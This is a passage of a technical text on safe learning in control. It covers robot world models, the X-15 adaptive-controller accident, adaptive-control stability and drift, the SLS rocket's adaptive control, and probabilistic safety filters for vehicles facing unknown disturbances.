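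Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias in published robot models. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early, then executed the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a model given extra training on the standard data still predicted success for 80% of the failures. Four versions of the model that were also trained on altered demonstrations predicted success for between 30% and 43% of the failures.

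The test was repeated on a physical arm that had to pick up and place a cup. The measure this time was how often the predicted outcome of a failing action looked more like a success than a failure. This happened in 27 of 30 cases for a model trained further on successes alone, and in 10 of 30 for a model that had also learned from executed failures.

Xu and colleagues also show why general pessimism isn't enough. On one group of simulated tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the actions that failed, but it also predicted failure for 99% of those that succeeded, so its predictions were useless for choosing between actions. A penalty on uncertain actions can similarly keep a controller away from danger without separating the dangerous unfamiliar actions from the safe ones.

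The type of failure in the data also mattered. With the same number of failures for each task, altered demonstrations separated the predicted values of successes and failures by 0.124 on average, while failures from the robot's ordinary attempts separated them by only 0.014. An altered demonstration starts exactly like a success and differs in one respect, which isolates the effect of that difference. Google's data-centre experiment had a similar advantage over the logs. But better predictions did not make the robots more successful. Average success across the simulated tasks was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% for the model trained further on the standard data.

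### Back to the real robot for more data

Altered demonstrations require someone to make a robot fail on purpose. This is acceptable with a plastic cup on a table, but not with a car at a junction. Many recent methods allow some real failures but limit their number.

In the real-robot test in *WoVR+* (2026), the controller first imitated 100 demonstrations per task. The robot then made 120 attempts at each task, which provided training data for the world model. The controller then improved through 50 rounds of updates inside the model, without any new real data. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a world model that was trained mostly in simulation and needed only ten failed attempts by the real robot to adapt. The adapted model correctly predicted how the arm would place a can that did not appear in those attempts.

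Other methods repeatedly collect new data on the robot. WoVR refines its world model as the controller changes, and Sharma and colleagues alternate between using real attempts to improve the model and using the improved model to train the next controller. These batch methods reduce the mismatch between the recordings and the new controller, but in every batch a controller trained in a faulty model has to act in the real world.

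### Where the danger goes

An agent that practises inside a model can make mistakes without breaking anything. An earlier Minecraft program, OpenAI's VPT, found diamonds after 194,000 hours of practice in the game itself. A single robot would need 22 years to collect that much experience, and for much of that time it would be run by a poorly trained controller. Dreamer 4, by contrast, practised without taking any actions in the real game. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains robots in a world model because practice on physical robots requires laborious resets and constant monitoring.

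Someone still has to collect the recordings safely. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the people who steered the arms mostly did this. *DreamFAR* (2026) describes a world model from Amazon that also learned from remotely controlled robots. Recordings of people can replace some of this work. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo first learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video that involved no robots. It still needed further training on data from the robot it was meant to model.

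Careful operators also avoid the situations that a safe controller most needs to know about. If an accident happens on average once in 1,000 hours, 62 hours of recordings have a 94% chance of containing no example of it. With 6,692 hours, the total length of the recordings with actions that Zholus and colleagues used, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the accident is equally likely whoever is in control, but a skilled person might have it once in 100,000 hours, and a new controller that moves faster might have it every day.

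The first real deployment is therefore still a test. Sharma and colleagues evaluated each finished controller in a world model before putting it on the robot, partly to check that it was safe to test. This can catch a controller that fails in the model, but not one that succeeds there only because of a model error. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three controllers in two world models and on a real robot, and the tasks looked easier in both models than they were.

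Even V-JEPA 2-AC, which needed no training data from the two laboratories, required some manual adjustment there. Its predictions depend on the camera's position, so Assran and colleagues tried different positions until they found one that worked well. The arm then reached its target in all 20 trials of the simplest task, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

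Neither Dreamer 4 nor V-JEPA 2-AC has a proven bound on its model's error, so neither can have a safety certificate like the one for constrained linear plants. V-JEPA 2-AC's limit on the size of each movement restricts how far the robot arm can go before the next picture, but not what it might hit on the way. At first, the main protection for people and equipment is the setting. The arm stands on a table, handles cups and boxes, and pauses for 16 seconds between movements. The pause gives a person nearby time to intervene, but an aircraft in flight cannot wait that long for its next command.

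## The X-15 crash of 1967: adapting in flight without a guarantee

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching an altitude of 354,200 feet (108 kilometres) and more than six times the speed of sound. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it glided to a landing about twelve minutes later. In between, it climbed above almost all of the atmosphere, where the air was too thin for its tail surfaces to work, and then fell back into thick air at high speed.

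The third X-15 had a controller that adjusted itself in flight to cope with these changes. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up on its way down, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

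### How the MH-96 set its gains

The controller was the MH-96, made by Minneapolis Honeywell. When the pilot moved the stick, a filter converted the movement into a desired rate of rotation. The controller compared this with the rate that gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by a gain K and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the desired rate closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate, because the surfaces take time to move and every correction arrives late.

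The highest usable gain, K, depends on how dense the air is. Let L be the rotational acceleration that one degree of surface movement produces, and suppose the aircraft starts to oscillate when L × K exceeds 10. In thin air, with L = 2, the gain can be as high as 5. Lower down, with L at, say, 20, the limit is 0.5, and a gain of 5 would be ten times too high. A controller could measure the air pressure and look up a suitable gain, but the Air Force and NASA wanted one that needed neither air measurements nor an accurate aerodynamic model.

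The MH-96 found the limit by going there. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

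y = |filtered controller output| − threshold

The filter passes only frequencies at which instability is likely. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

The MH-96 learned during operation, but it did not identify a model and never estimated L. The oscillation showed only that L × K was near its limit, separately for pitch, roll and yaw. It also provided the excitation for learning, so no separate test signal was needed, but it was the start of the instability that the controller was supposed to prevent.

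The MH-96 adaptive control system worked well for years. During the return to the atmosphere, it damped out unwanted motions earlier than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s, and NASA judged it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even with aerodynamic properties that made the aircraft uncontrollable without it. The third X-15 completed 64 flights before the accident, but at 95% confidence, that record was still compatible with a loss rate as high as one in every 22 flights.

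### Errors in both directions

Turbulence, structural vibration, the pilot's own commands and electrical noise could also produce signals at the monitored frequencies and push the gain down, as oscillation did. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the controller so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small steering rockets the X-15 used at high altitude.

The MH-96 engaged the steering rockets automatically when its gain was high, because a high gain indicated that the tail surfaces had become ineffective. A false reduction in gain could therefore also shut off the rockets when the aircraft had no other means of steering. The engineers found this problem on the simulator and changed the design to tolerate brief dips in gain.

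The gain could also become too high. The mechanical linkage had some slack, so small movements in smooth flight did not reach the control surfaces. No oscillation appeared, and the gain therefore drifted past its limit. During descent, the same slack delayed the gain reduction that thicker air required. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation. On two earlier flights, the pilot briefly lost control of roll after such saturation.

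Saturation was dangerous because the surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second. If the controller commanded a surface to swing 10 degrees either way once a second, the surface would need to reach 63 degrees per second to follow. Limited to 26, it would swing only 6.5 degrees either way and reverse about 0.14 seconds late. If the commanded swing doubled to 20 degrees, the delay would grow to about 0.2 seconds. A larger oscillation therefore delays the corrections more, which can keep the oscillation going. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch oscillation could use all their available speed and leave none for roll.

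This calculation is a simple case of *describing function* analysis, which replaces a nonlinear component with its approximate effect on a sine wave. The method was available when the X-15 flew. NASA (2015) reports that Jeb Orr, an engineer who later studied the accident, used the method to understand the X-15's oscillation and warned that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the problem.

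### Flight 3-65

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timed account of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released Adams's X-15 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wing tip began to arc. The experiment had caused no trouble on lower flights, but nobody had tested it for high altitude, where thin air makes arcing easier. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds.

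Adams soon reported that two malfunction lights had come on, one for the flight-data computer and one for the instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that some experiments required. The display did not show which mode it was in. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft banked further than intended, and its nose began to drift slowly to the right.

At 10:32:28 Adams reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged. Ground controllers told him three more times that the flight looked good. Their data was noisy, and they apparently had no direct display of his heading, since the accident board later recommended adding one to the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*.

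Just after the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the steering rockets with a separate stick, but he did not correct the drift. Barshi and colleagues think he probably responded to the display as if it were in its normal mode. He also left the MH-96 engaged, although he was supposed to disengage it when using this stick.

At 10:34:01 the pilot reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the control surfaces began swinging back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft was falling towards 65,000 feet, where the air is more than ten times as dense as at 118,000 feet, so the gain would have had to drop sharply within seconds. The forces reached 15 times gravity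 vertically and 8 times laterally. At 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up.

### What began the accident and what prevented recovery

The accident began with the experiment. Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of equipment that was not considered critical to flight. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to bad data and possible control problems. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. The original accident board suspected that Adams was prone to a form of disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

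The oscillation came later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads it caused broke up the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the break-up. Even then, Adams might not have survived, because he would still have had to recover from an inverted dive at more than four times the speed of sound.

The adaptive controller may have contributed earlier too. Electrical noise from the arcing lowered its gains, and low gains could disengage the steering rockets. The engineers had allowed for brief dips in the gains, but the arcing lasted much longer. This would explain why Adams had only intermittent use of the rockets during the wing-rocking manoeuvre. Barshi and colleagues list as a contributing factor a design that let a failure in the adaptive system interfere with the pilot's control.

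Dydek and colleagues put more emphasis on the control algorithm, arguing that the crash highlighted the MH-96's lack of a stability proof. In their simulation, the right tail surface suddenly loses 80% of its effectiveness. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifts off its heading, leaves its planned path near the peak and spins. It completes the flight when they use a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have returned safely with a modern controller.

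The simulation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 80% loss is their assumption about what the electrical disturbance did. Their model includes an engine, tail surfaces and a rudder, but it leaves out sensor dynamics and the steering rockets, which matter most near the peak. They relied on a history of the flight based on radio transcripts, while Barshi and colleagues had telemetry that included the MH-96's gains. Even a proof that the control loop was stable would not have helped Adams recognize which mode his display was in. In a later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) write more cautiously that the interaction between controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

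### A stability proof and a small omission

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. In 1985, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample in which such controllers became unstable because the plant had some fast dynamics that the model left out. The designer's model of their plant is

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where y is the output and u the input. The output should behave like a reference model, dm/dt = −3m + 3r, where r is the command. The controller applies u = k_r r − k_y y. If the designer knew the plant, the gains k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1 would give a perfect match. In *model reference adaptive control*, the controller instead adjusts both gains in response to the error e = y − m:

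dk_y/dt = γ e y

dk_r/dt = −γ e r

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove stability, one adds up the squared errors in the output and the gains:

V = e²/2 + [(k_y − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²]/γ

Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e². V can never increase, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit. This is a *Lyapunov* proof, which establishes that a system is stable by using a quantity that never increases as the system evolves.

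In the counterexample, the input reaches the plant through a component that the simple model omits. This component settles in about a third of a second, while the plant takes several seconds, but it still limits how large k_y can be. The simple model is stable for any positive k_y, whereas the system with the extra component becomes unstable once k_y exceeds about 17. At that limit it oscillates about 2.6 times a second.

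Suppose the command contains a sine wave at this frequency. The real output lags half a cycle behind the command, while the reference model's output lags less than a quarter of a cycle. No stable pair of gains can remove this difference, so the error persists and the adaptation continues. On average, the adaptation raises k_y until the system becomes unstable. The proof is mathematically correct, but it applies to a plant without the extra component.

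### Drift when nothing happens

The system can also fail when the command is constant. The settled output is then correct whenever 2k_r = 1 + 2k_y. The gains k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1 satisfy this equation, but so do k_r = 18.5 and k_y = 18, which are unstable on the real plant. As with the settled oven, the data do not distinguish between the two pairs, so small disturbances can move the gains from the first pair towards the second. Engineers call this *parameter drift*.

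It is easiest to see when the command is zero. The reference output is then zero too, so e = y and

dk_y/dt = γ y²

The right-hand side is never negative, so measurement noise in either direction raises the gain. With γ = 1 and noise that keeps the measured output at a root-mean-square value of 0.1, k_y rises by 0.01 per second and takes about 27 minutes to climb from 1 to 17. The control looks nearly perfect for most of that time, and then the system starts to oscillate.

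The MH-96 used a different rule, but its gain also drifted too high in smooth flight, when slack in the linkage hid the oscillation that would have indicated the gain was too high. In both cases, the controller kept adapting after the data stopped being informative.

### Keeping adaptation within limits

Persistent excitation can prevent drift, at the cost of constantly disturbing the plant. A designer can also stop the adaptation whenever the error is no larger than the expected noise, or add *leakage*, which pulls the gain back to a default value:

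dk_y/dt = γ y² − σ(k_y − 1)

With σ = 0.01 and the same noise as before, k_y settles at 2. But if the noise is five times as large, the formula gives 26, far beyond the stable range. Leakage also pulls the gain towards its default even when the default is wrong.

A fixed cap on the gain is a more direct protection. Dydek and colleagues' controller includes a bound on its adaptive parameters for this reason. To choose a cap of 10 in the example, though, the designer needs to know that the real limit is higher than 10, and that limit depends on the dynamics missing from the model. (Methods with explicit probability bounds on safety also need assumptions of this kind.)

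NASA combined leakage and a cap in the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. Engineers first design a conventional controller from a model of the rocket, using gains that follow a schedule during the ascent. An adaptive component then multiplies the controller's output by a factor k. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA’s Space Launch System*, give a simplified rule for it:

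(1/c) dk/dt = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1)

The constant c sets the speed of adaptation. The term y_e raises k when the rocket responds differently from a reference model. The term y_s lowers k when the steering commands contain rapid oscillations, an idea that came partly from the X-15. The last term, leakage, returns k to 1 when neither of the others is active.

The early SLS design kept k between 0.5 and 2. Engineers could therefore check before any flight that the rocket remained stable at both limits and as the gain varied between them. Unlike the MH-96, the SLS controller does not keep raising the gain until an oscillation appears.

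VanZwieten and colleagues cite the 1995 loss of the Conestoga rocket as one that such a component might have prevented. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of the ways the rocket could bend, and they had not done a full vibration test of the assembled vehicle. In flight, the controller and the bending reinforced each other, and the steering system oscillated until it ran out of hydraulic fluid. The error was in a model learned before flight, but it led to an oscillation much like the X-15's.

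The SLS controller still lacks a complete stability proof. A Lyapunov proof covers a modified version of the terms that raise the gain and return it to 1. VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no similar proof technique for the term that lowers the gain, so the engineers used describing functions. They also tested the controller in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slower response. The jet flew 95 trajectories, some of which simulated severe faults.

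SLS first flew on Artemis I, without a crew, on 16 November 2022. The factor k generally stayed within 10% of 1. It changed more in yaw as the boosters burned out, but remained within the range that simulations had predicted. On 1 April 2026, the rocket launched four astronauts on Artemis II, and its core stage shut down and separated as planned, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration and deep-space systems validation* reports. Normal ascents give the adaptive component little to correct. They are good evidence that it does no harm when the model is right, but the evidence that it can save a rocket whose model is wrong still comes from analysis, simulation and the F/A-18 tests.

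## A vehicle in an unknown disturbance: tightening the limits while learning

The MH-96 found its limit by raising the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate. Farokhi and colleagues work in the opposite direction. Their vehicle starts with a wide margin around every obstacle and narrows it as measurements show how strongly the surroundings push the vehicle off course. They assume that engineers already know how the vehicle responds to its inputs, so only the disturbance is left to learn:

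x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + G(x(t)) u(t) + w(t)

The function f gives the next state when there is no input, and G gives the effect of the input. Both are known and may be nonlinear. The disturbance w(t) is Gaussian with an unknown mean and an unknown *covariance* Σ, a matrix that describes how widely w varies in each direction.

Because f and G are known, the vehicle can get an exact sample of w by subtracting its predicted state from the state it actually reaches. It learns as much about the wind from a gentle input as from any other, so it doesn't face the conflict between steering and learning that makes dual control difficult.

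At every step, the method updates its estimate of the disturbance, uses that estimate to compute a margin, and corrects the input that another controller proposed.

### From samples to a margin

Suppose first that the mean is known to be zero. After t samples, the estimate of the covariance is the average

Σ̂ = (w(1) w(1)ᵀ + … + w(t) w(t)ᵀ)/t

The next disturbance w can then be measured against this estimate:

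D = wᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ w

With one state, D is w² divided by the estimated variance, so a push of three estimated standard deviations has D = 9. If the estimate were exact, D would average n, the number of states. But a few samples sometimes give an estimate that is far too small, and dividing by it makes D very large. For Gaussian disturbances the average is

n t/(t − n − 1)

provided that t is greater than n + 1. With fewer samples there is no finite average.

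*Markov's inequality* turns this average into a probability. A quantity that is never negative can exceed k times its average with probability at most 1/k. If passengers wait five minutes for a bus on average, at most one in twenty can wait longer than 100 minutes. For a permitted failure probability δ, it follows that D exceeds m² with probability at most δ, where

m = √(n t/(δ (t − n − 1)))

The disturbances with D no larger than m² fill an ellipsoid, or an ellipse if there are two states. It reaches m estimated standard deviations from the centre in every direction.

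Now suppose that a wall imposes the limit gᵀx ≤ h, where g is an arrow of length one pointing at the wall. The worst disturbance in the ellipsoid pushes the vehicle a distance m s towards the wall, where s = √(gᵀΣ̂g) is the estimated standard deviation in that direction. The vehicle therefore stays inside the limit for every disturbance in the ellipsoid if

gᵀ(f(x) + G(x)u) ≤ h − m s

This tightened constraint applies to the predicted state, which the controller can calculate, and it implies that the actual next state satisfies the original limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Having several walls doesn't raise the risk above δ, because a disturbance inside the ellipsoid can't push the vehicle past any of their limits.

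### Correcting the input as little as possible

A *safety filter* leaves a proposed input unchanged if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe input. Farokhi and colleagues' filter chooses the input to apply by minimising its squared difference from the proposed one, subject to the tightened limits. The proposal can come from a human pilot, a conventional controller or a partly trained reinforcement learning program.

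Suppose a small boat has two states, its positions east and north in metres. Each second it moves by the commanded distance plus a random push from the wind. A quay wall lies at 10 metres east, the boat is at 6, and its pilot asks for 3 metres east and 1 north. The estimated standard deviation is 0.2 metres in each direction, and δ is 0.05.

After four samples, m is about 12.6. The margin is 2.5 metres, so the predicted position must not be further east than 7.5 metres. The filter reduces the eastward command from 3 metres to 1.5 and leaves the northward command unchanged. After ten samples, m is 7.6 and the filter allows an eastward command of 2.5 metres. After 100, m is 6.4 and the filter allows 2.7 metres. More samples beyond that hardly help, because m never falls below √(2/0.05), or about 6.3.

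### Most of the margin comes from the inequality

If the covariance were known exactly, an ellipse of 2.45 standard deviations would contain 95% of Gaussian disturbances. Even with unlimited data, the Markov margin is more than two and a half times as wide, because Markov's inequality uses only the average of D and must cover the least favourable distribution with that average.

Farokhi and colleagues also derive a tighter version from *Chebyshev's inequality*, which uses the variance of D as well as its average. The variance is finite only when t is greater than n + 3, so with two states the boat needs at least six samples to use this version. The multiplier is 4.5 after ten samples and falls to 3.3 with unlimited data.

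For Gaussian disturbances the inequality can be avoided altogether. The statistician Harold Hotelling worked out the exact distribution of D in 1931, and with two states it leads to a short formula for the multiplier:

m = √(t (δ^(−2/(t−1)) − 1))

The table compares the three for two states and δ = 0.05.

| Samples | Markov | Chebyshev | Exact, if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6 | not available | 5.0 |
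| 10 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.45 |

With the exact multiplier, the boat's margin would be one metre after four samples, so it could already carry out the pilot's 3-metre command. In the Gaussian case, then, most of the early caution comes from the proof technique and only a small part from the shortage of data.

If the disturbance has an unknown mean, as when a steady current pushes the boat, the ellipse is centered on the estimated mean and grows slightly to allow for error in that estimate. By the same Markov argument, the multiplier after ten samples rises from 7.6 to 8.1.

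### The simulated robot

Farokhi and colleagues simulated a *unicycle* robot, a standard model of a wheeled vehicle that can drive forwards and turn but cannot move sideways. Its three states are its two position coordinates and its heading. The robot had to avoid ten obstacles, and δ was 0.3.

The paper plots one run, which it describes as typical, and gives no collision counts. The run shows that the filter can be computed and that the robot can use it to get past obstacles, but one run is too few to test a probability of failure. A permitted failure rate of 30% per step would also be unacceptable for a real vehicle.

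The real risk is much lower. With three states and δ = 0.3, the Markov multiplier approaches 3.2, and a Gaussian push towards a straight wall exceeds 3.2 standard deviations less than once in a thousand steps. The choice of 0.3 is perhaps a way of compensating for a loose inequality, because δ = 0.05 would have required margins about two and a half times as wide.

### Pushes that are not Gaussian

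Farokhi and colleagues extend the method to disturbances that are not Gaussian. Looser inequalities are more useful here because the exact multiplier can fail badly if large gusts are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. If the covariance is known, the Markov margin holds for every distribution with that covariance.

Learning the covariance is harder. If the disturbance is zero except for one violent shove every 2,000 steps on average, a hundred samples have a 95% chance of containing no shove. The estimated covariance would then be zero, and the boat would set its margin to zero. No formula based on the samples alone can prevent this, so the designer has to rule out such disturbances, for example by assuming a maximum size for any shove.

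Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Stochastic MPC under Unknown Noise Distribution*, make exactly this assumption. Their plant is linear with known A and B, and the disturbance has zero mean, an unknown distribution and a known largest size. For each limit, their controller uses the smaller of two margins. One is the largest possible push. The other is

√((1 − α)/α) × the standard deviation towards the limit

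where α is the permitted failure probability at that limit. For α = 0.05 the factor is 4.36, lower than the boat's 6.3 because it protects one side and not all directions at once. Without further assumptions about the distribution it cannot be lower. A disturbance that pushes the boat 4.36 standard deviations towards the wall one time in twenty, and slightly away from it otherwise, reaches exactly that far.

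Learning while operating is much slower without the Gaussian assumption. The controller doesn't know the standard deviation at first, so it uses an upper bound that shrinks as samples arrive. Suppose no push can exceed 1 metre, the true standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and the bound should hold with 95% confidence at all times. The margin could eventually fall to 0.44 metres, but by Stamouli and colleagues' formula it stays at 1 metre for about the first 5,900 samples and is still 0.91 metres after 10,000.

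Other methods, such as *conformal prediction*, take the margin directly from past errors. If 20 prediction errors are equally likely to come in any order, the last is the largest with probability 1/20. A margin equal to the largest of the first 19 errors therefore fails at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction in a safety filter for nonlinear robots and assumes no particular noise distribution. Its chance constraint, like Farokhi and colleagues', covers only the next state.

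### Pushes that depend on the place

Farokhi and colleagues also treat Gaussian disturbances whose mean and covariance change with the vehicle's state, for example when wind is stronger at the corner of a building than in its shelter. The designer can then infer little about the wind at the corner from samples taken in the shelter without assuming something about how quickly conditions change from place to place.

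Control and learning conflict here again. If the filter keeps the boat away from the quay, the boat collects no samples of the eddies there, so the margin near the quay has to stay wide. Someone has to decide whether to bring the boat closer to sample the eddies.

Drones face an unknown disturbance near the floor, where air from the rotors rebounds and changes the lift. In *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control*, Akella, Wei and colleagues (2023) flew a drone exposed to this ground effect, wind and the pull of a tether. They first flew it with an ordinary controller and recorded the gaps between its predicted and actual motion. They then fitted these gaps with Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between measurements and gives an error range at each point. They report that the learned disturbance model dramatically improved the original controller's performance.

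*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a drone that learns to fly behind a safety filter. Many such filters assume a fixed maximum disturbance and compute their safe sets before training starts. This one uses a regression on recent states, actions and disturbances to predict new disturbance bounds, and recomputes the safe sets during training. It represents the sets of reachable states as *zonotopes*, symmetric, flat-sided shapes that are quick to compute with, so it runs on consumer hardware. The updated bounds restricted the learning program less. But a bound predicted from recent experience can fail when safety most depends on it, in the first seconds of a new kind of gust.

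### One step or the whole run

Farokhi and colleagues' guarantee covers each step separately. If δ = 0.05 and failures are independent, a boat that ran the full 5% risk at every step would have a 99.4% chance of hitting the quay within 100 steps.

A designer who wants a total risk of at most 5% over 100 steps can use the *union bound*, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, even if the failures are related. Each step may then fail with probability at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The Markov multiplier for two states is then √(2/0.0005), about 63, so the boat would have to stay 12.6 metres from every wall, which few harbours have room for.

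The other multipliers grow much more slowly. With unlimited data and δ = 0.0005, Chebyshev's inequality gives a multiplier of 9.6, which would make the boat's margin 1.9 metres. The exact Gaussian calculation gives 3.9, which would make it 0.8 metres.

If the disturbances are Gaussian, even the original Markov margin for δ = 0.05 is enough for the whole run. After four samples, the next push has a 0.4% chance of leaving the ellipse, by Hotelling's distribution. After ten, the chance is 0.02%, and it keeps falling. Over the 100 steps after the fourth sample, the risk adds up to about 1%, almost all of it in the first few steps. A designer could therefore reduce the total risk more efficiently by waiting for a few more samples before approaching a wall than by widening the margin for the whole run.

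Guarantees for long runs can also be weaker than they seem. Stamouli and colleagues criticise earlier work in which the confidence level applies to each step's estimates separately, so the probability that all the estimates are right falls the longer the system runs. Their own bound on the variance holds, with a fixed probability, at all steps simultaneously. But the bound covers only the estimates, and even when these are right, each step may still break a limit with probability α.

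The risk over a whole run can be bounded without dividing it equally among the steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) does this by applying *Freedman's inequality* to *control barrier functions*. The inequality limits how far a sum of random changes is likely to drift, given their variance and largest size. Control barrier functions measure how far a state is from danger and restrict how quickly a controller may reduce that distance. This calculation lets small pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas the union bound only adds up the risks of the individual steps.

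### When no input is safe enough

The filter needs at least one input that satisfies the tightened limits. Suppose the boat enters a channel 4 metres wide. After four samples it needs a margin of 2.5 metres on each side, so no position in the channel is far enough from both sides. After ten samples the margin is 1.5 metres, which leaves a strip about 1 metre wide. The boat could have entered safely if it had first gathered six more samples outside.

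Limited thrust can also leave the boat outside the guarantee. Suppose a gust pushes it to 9 metres east when the tightened limit is 7.5. If the boat can move only 1 metre per second, it cannot get back in one step, and the guarantee no longer applies. Gaussian gusts can be arbitrarily large, so a boat with limited thrust always faces this risk. A filter that checks only one step ahead also lacks recursive feasibility, meaning that an action it allows now may leave no safe action at the next step. A heavy vehicle may therefore start braking too late.

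Stamouli and colleagues avoid these failures by using a known bound on the disturbance. Their controller plans several steps ahead, starts with a margin for the largest possible disturbance, and only relaxes its limits from there. So if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too (recursive feasibility). As the margins shrink, the controller can reach targets closer to the limits than a worst-case design would allow.

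In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) address the case where no safe input is available. They note that most other work assumes a safe backup controller for this situation. Their method chooses inputs that help it learn until the model is accurate enough for the filter to work again. The boat outside the channel could explore like this without danger, but a boat already drifting towards the wall would have to gather the data before reaching it.

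### Would it be better to collect the samples first?

The boat could also learn about the wind before starting work. It could drift in open water for 100 seconds, compute a multiplier of 6.4 and keep the resulting margin from then on. A boat that worked from the start would have the same estimate after 100 seconds, because the samples don't depend on what it was doing. It would also have done 100 seconds of cautious work, and its samples would come from the place where it operates, and the wind may be different in open water.

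The gain from simultaneous learning is fairly small if open water is available for practice. The margin narrows mostly within the first ten samples, and a margin frozen after 100 samples is less than 2% wider than the limit. Simultaneous learning is more valuable where there is no harmless place to practise, or where each sample takes an hour.

Updating the estimate could also help when the weather changes, but a plain average adapts too slowly. Suppose the boat has collected 1,000 samples in calm weather, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, when a storm raises the true standard deviation to 1 metre. Ten seconds later, the estimate has typically risen to only 0.22 metres and the margin is 1.4 metres. The storm then pushes the boat towards the wall by more than this margin about 8% of the time, above the permitted 5%. Using only the latest samples would make the boat react faster, but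 the multiplier would rise again to its small-sample value.

The method can skip a separate learning phase because it relies on prior knowledge and assumptions. The designer must already know the boat's dynamics, and the boat must measure its position without error. The disturbances must be independent and have the same distribution at every step. For the steps before the Markov formula applies, Farokhi and colleagues give a version that needs a known upper bound on the covariance. If the designer is sure that the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 metres in any direction, a margin of 6.3 × 0.5, or 3.2 metres, is safe from the first second. That bound would most likely come from earlier measurements of the wind.

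The most restrictive assumption is that the dynamics are known. Hutchinson and colleagues instead assume that the disturbance covariance is known and that A and B are unknown. Their algorithm begins with a period of random inputs to get a first estimate of the dynamics. Excitation is needed to learn how a vehicle responds, but not to learn about the wind.

A small mistake in the dynamics can also make the filter's margin too small. If the boat's thrusters are 10% weaker than its model predicts, a command to move 0.5 metres falls 0.05 metres short, and the filter treats the shortfall as wind. After a quiet hour of such commands, the margin covers errors of that size. Then the pilot commands a move of 5 metres away from the wall, and the boat falls half a metre short. Because the error grows with the size of the command, the earlier samples don't predict it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with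 Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) drops the assumption of known dynamics and requires the limits to hold with a chosen probability throughout an uninterrupted run.

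## Robots exploring unknown nonlinear dynamics: keeping a safe way back

The designer of the boat knew how it responds to its thrusters and only had to learn the wind. When a robot picks up an unfamiliar load, its own response is unknown and may vary with position or speed. If it does, measurements near the starting point reveal little about distant states, so the robot has to go there to learn more. If nobody can carry it back to the start after each attempt, it also has to plan its own return with an incomplete model.

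### A tunnel with an unknown current

Suppose an underwater robot explores a straight tunnel from its dock to a turbine 20 metres away. The current flows towards the turbine, and its speed varies along the tunnel. The robot can swim at most 1 metre per second, so it can return only if the current is slower than this all the way back to the dock. Nothing visible marks the point of no return, which may be ten metres before the turbine.

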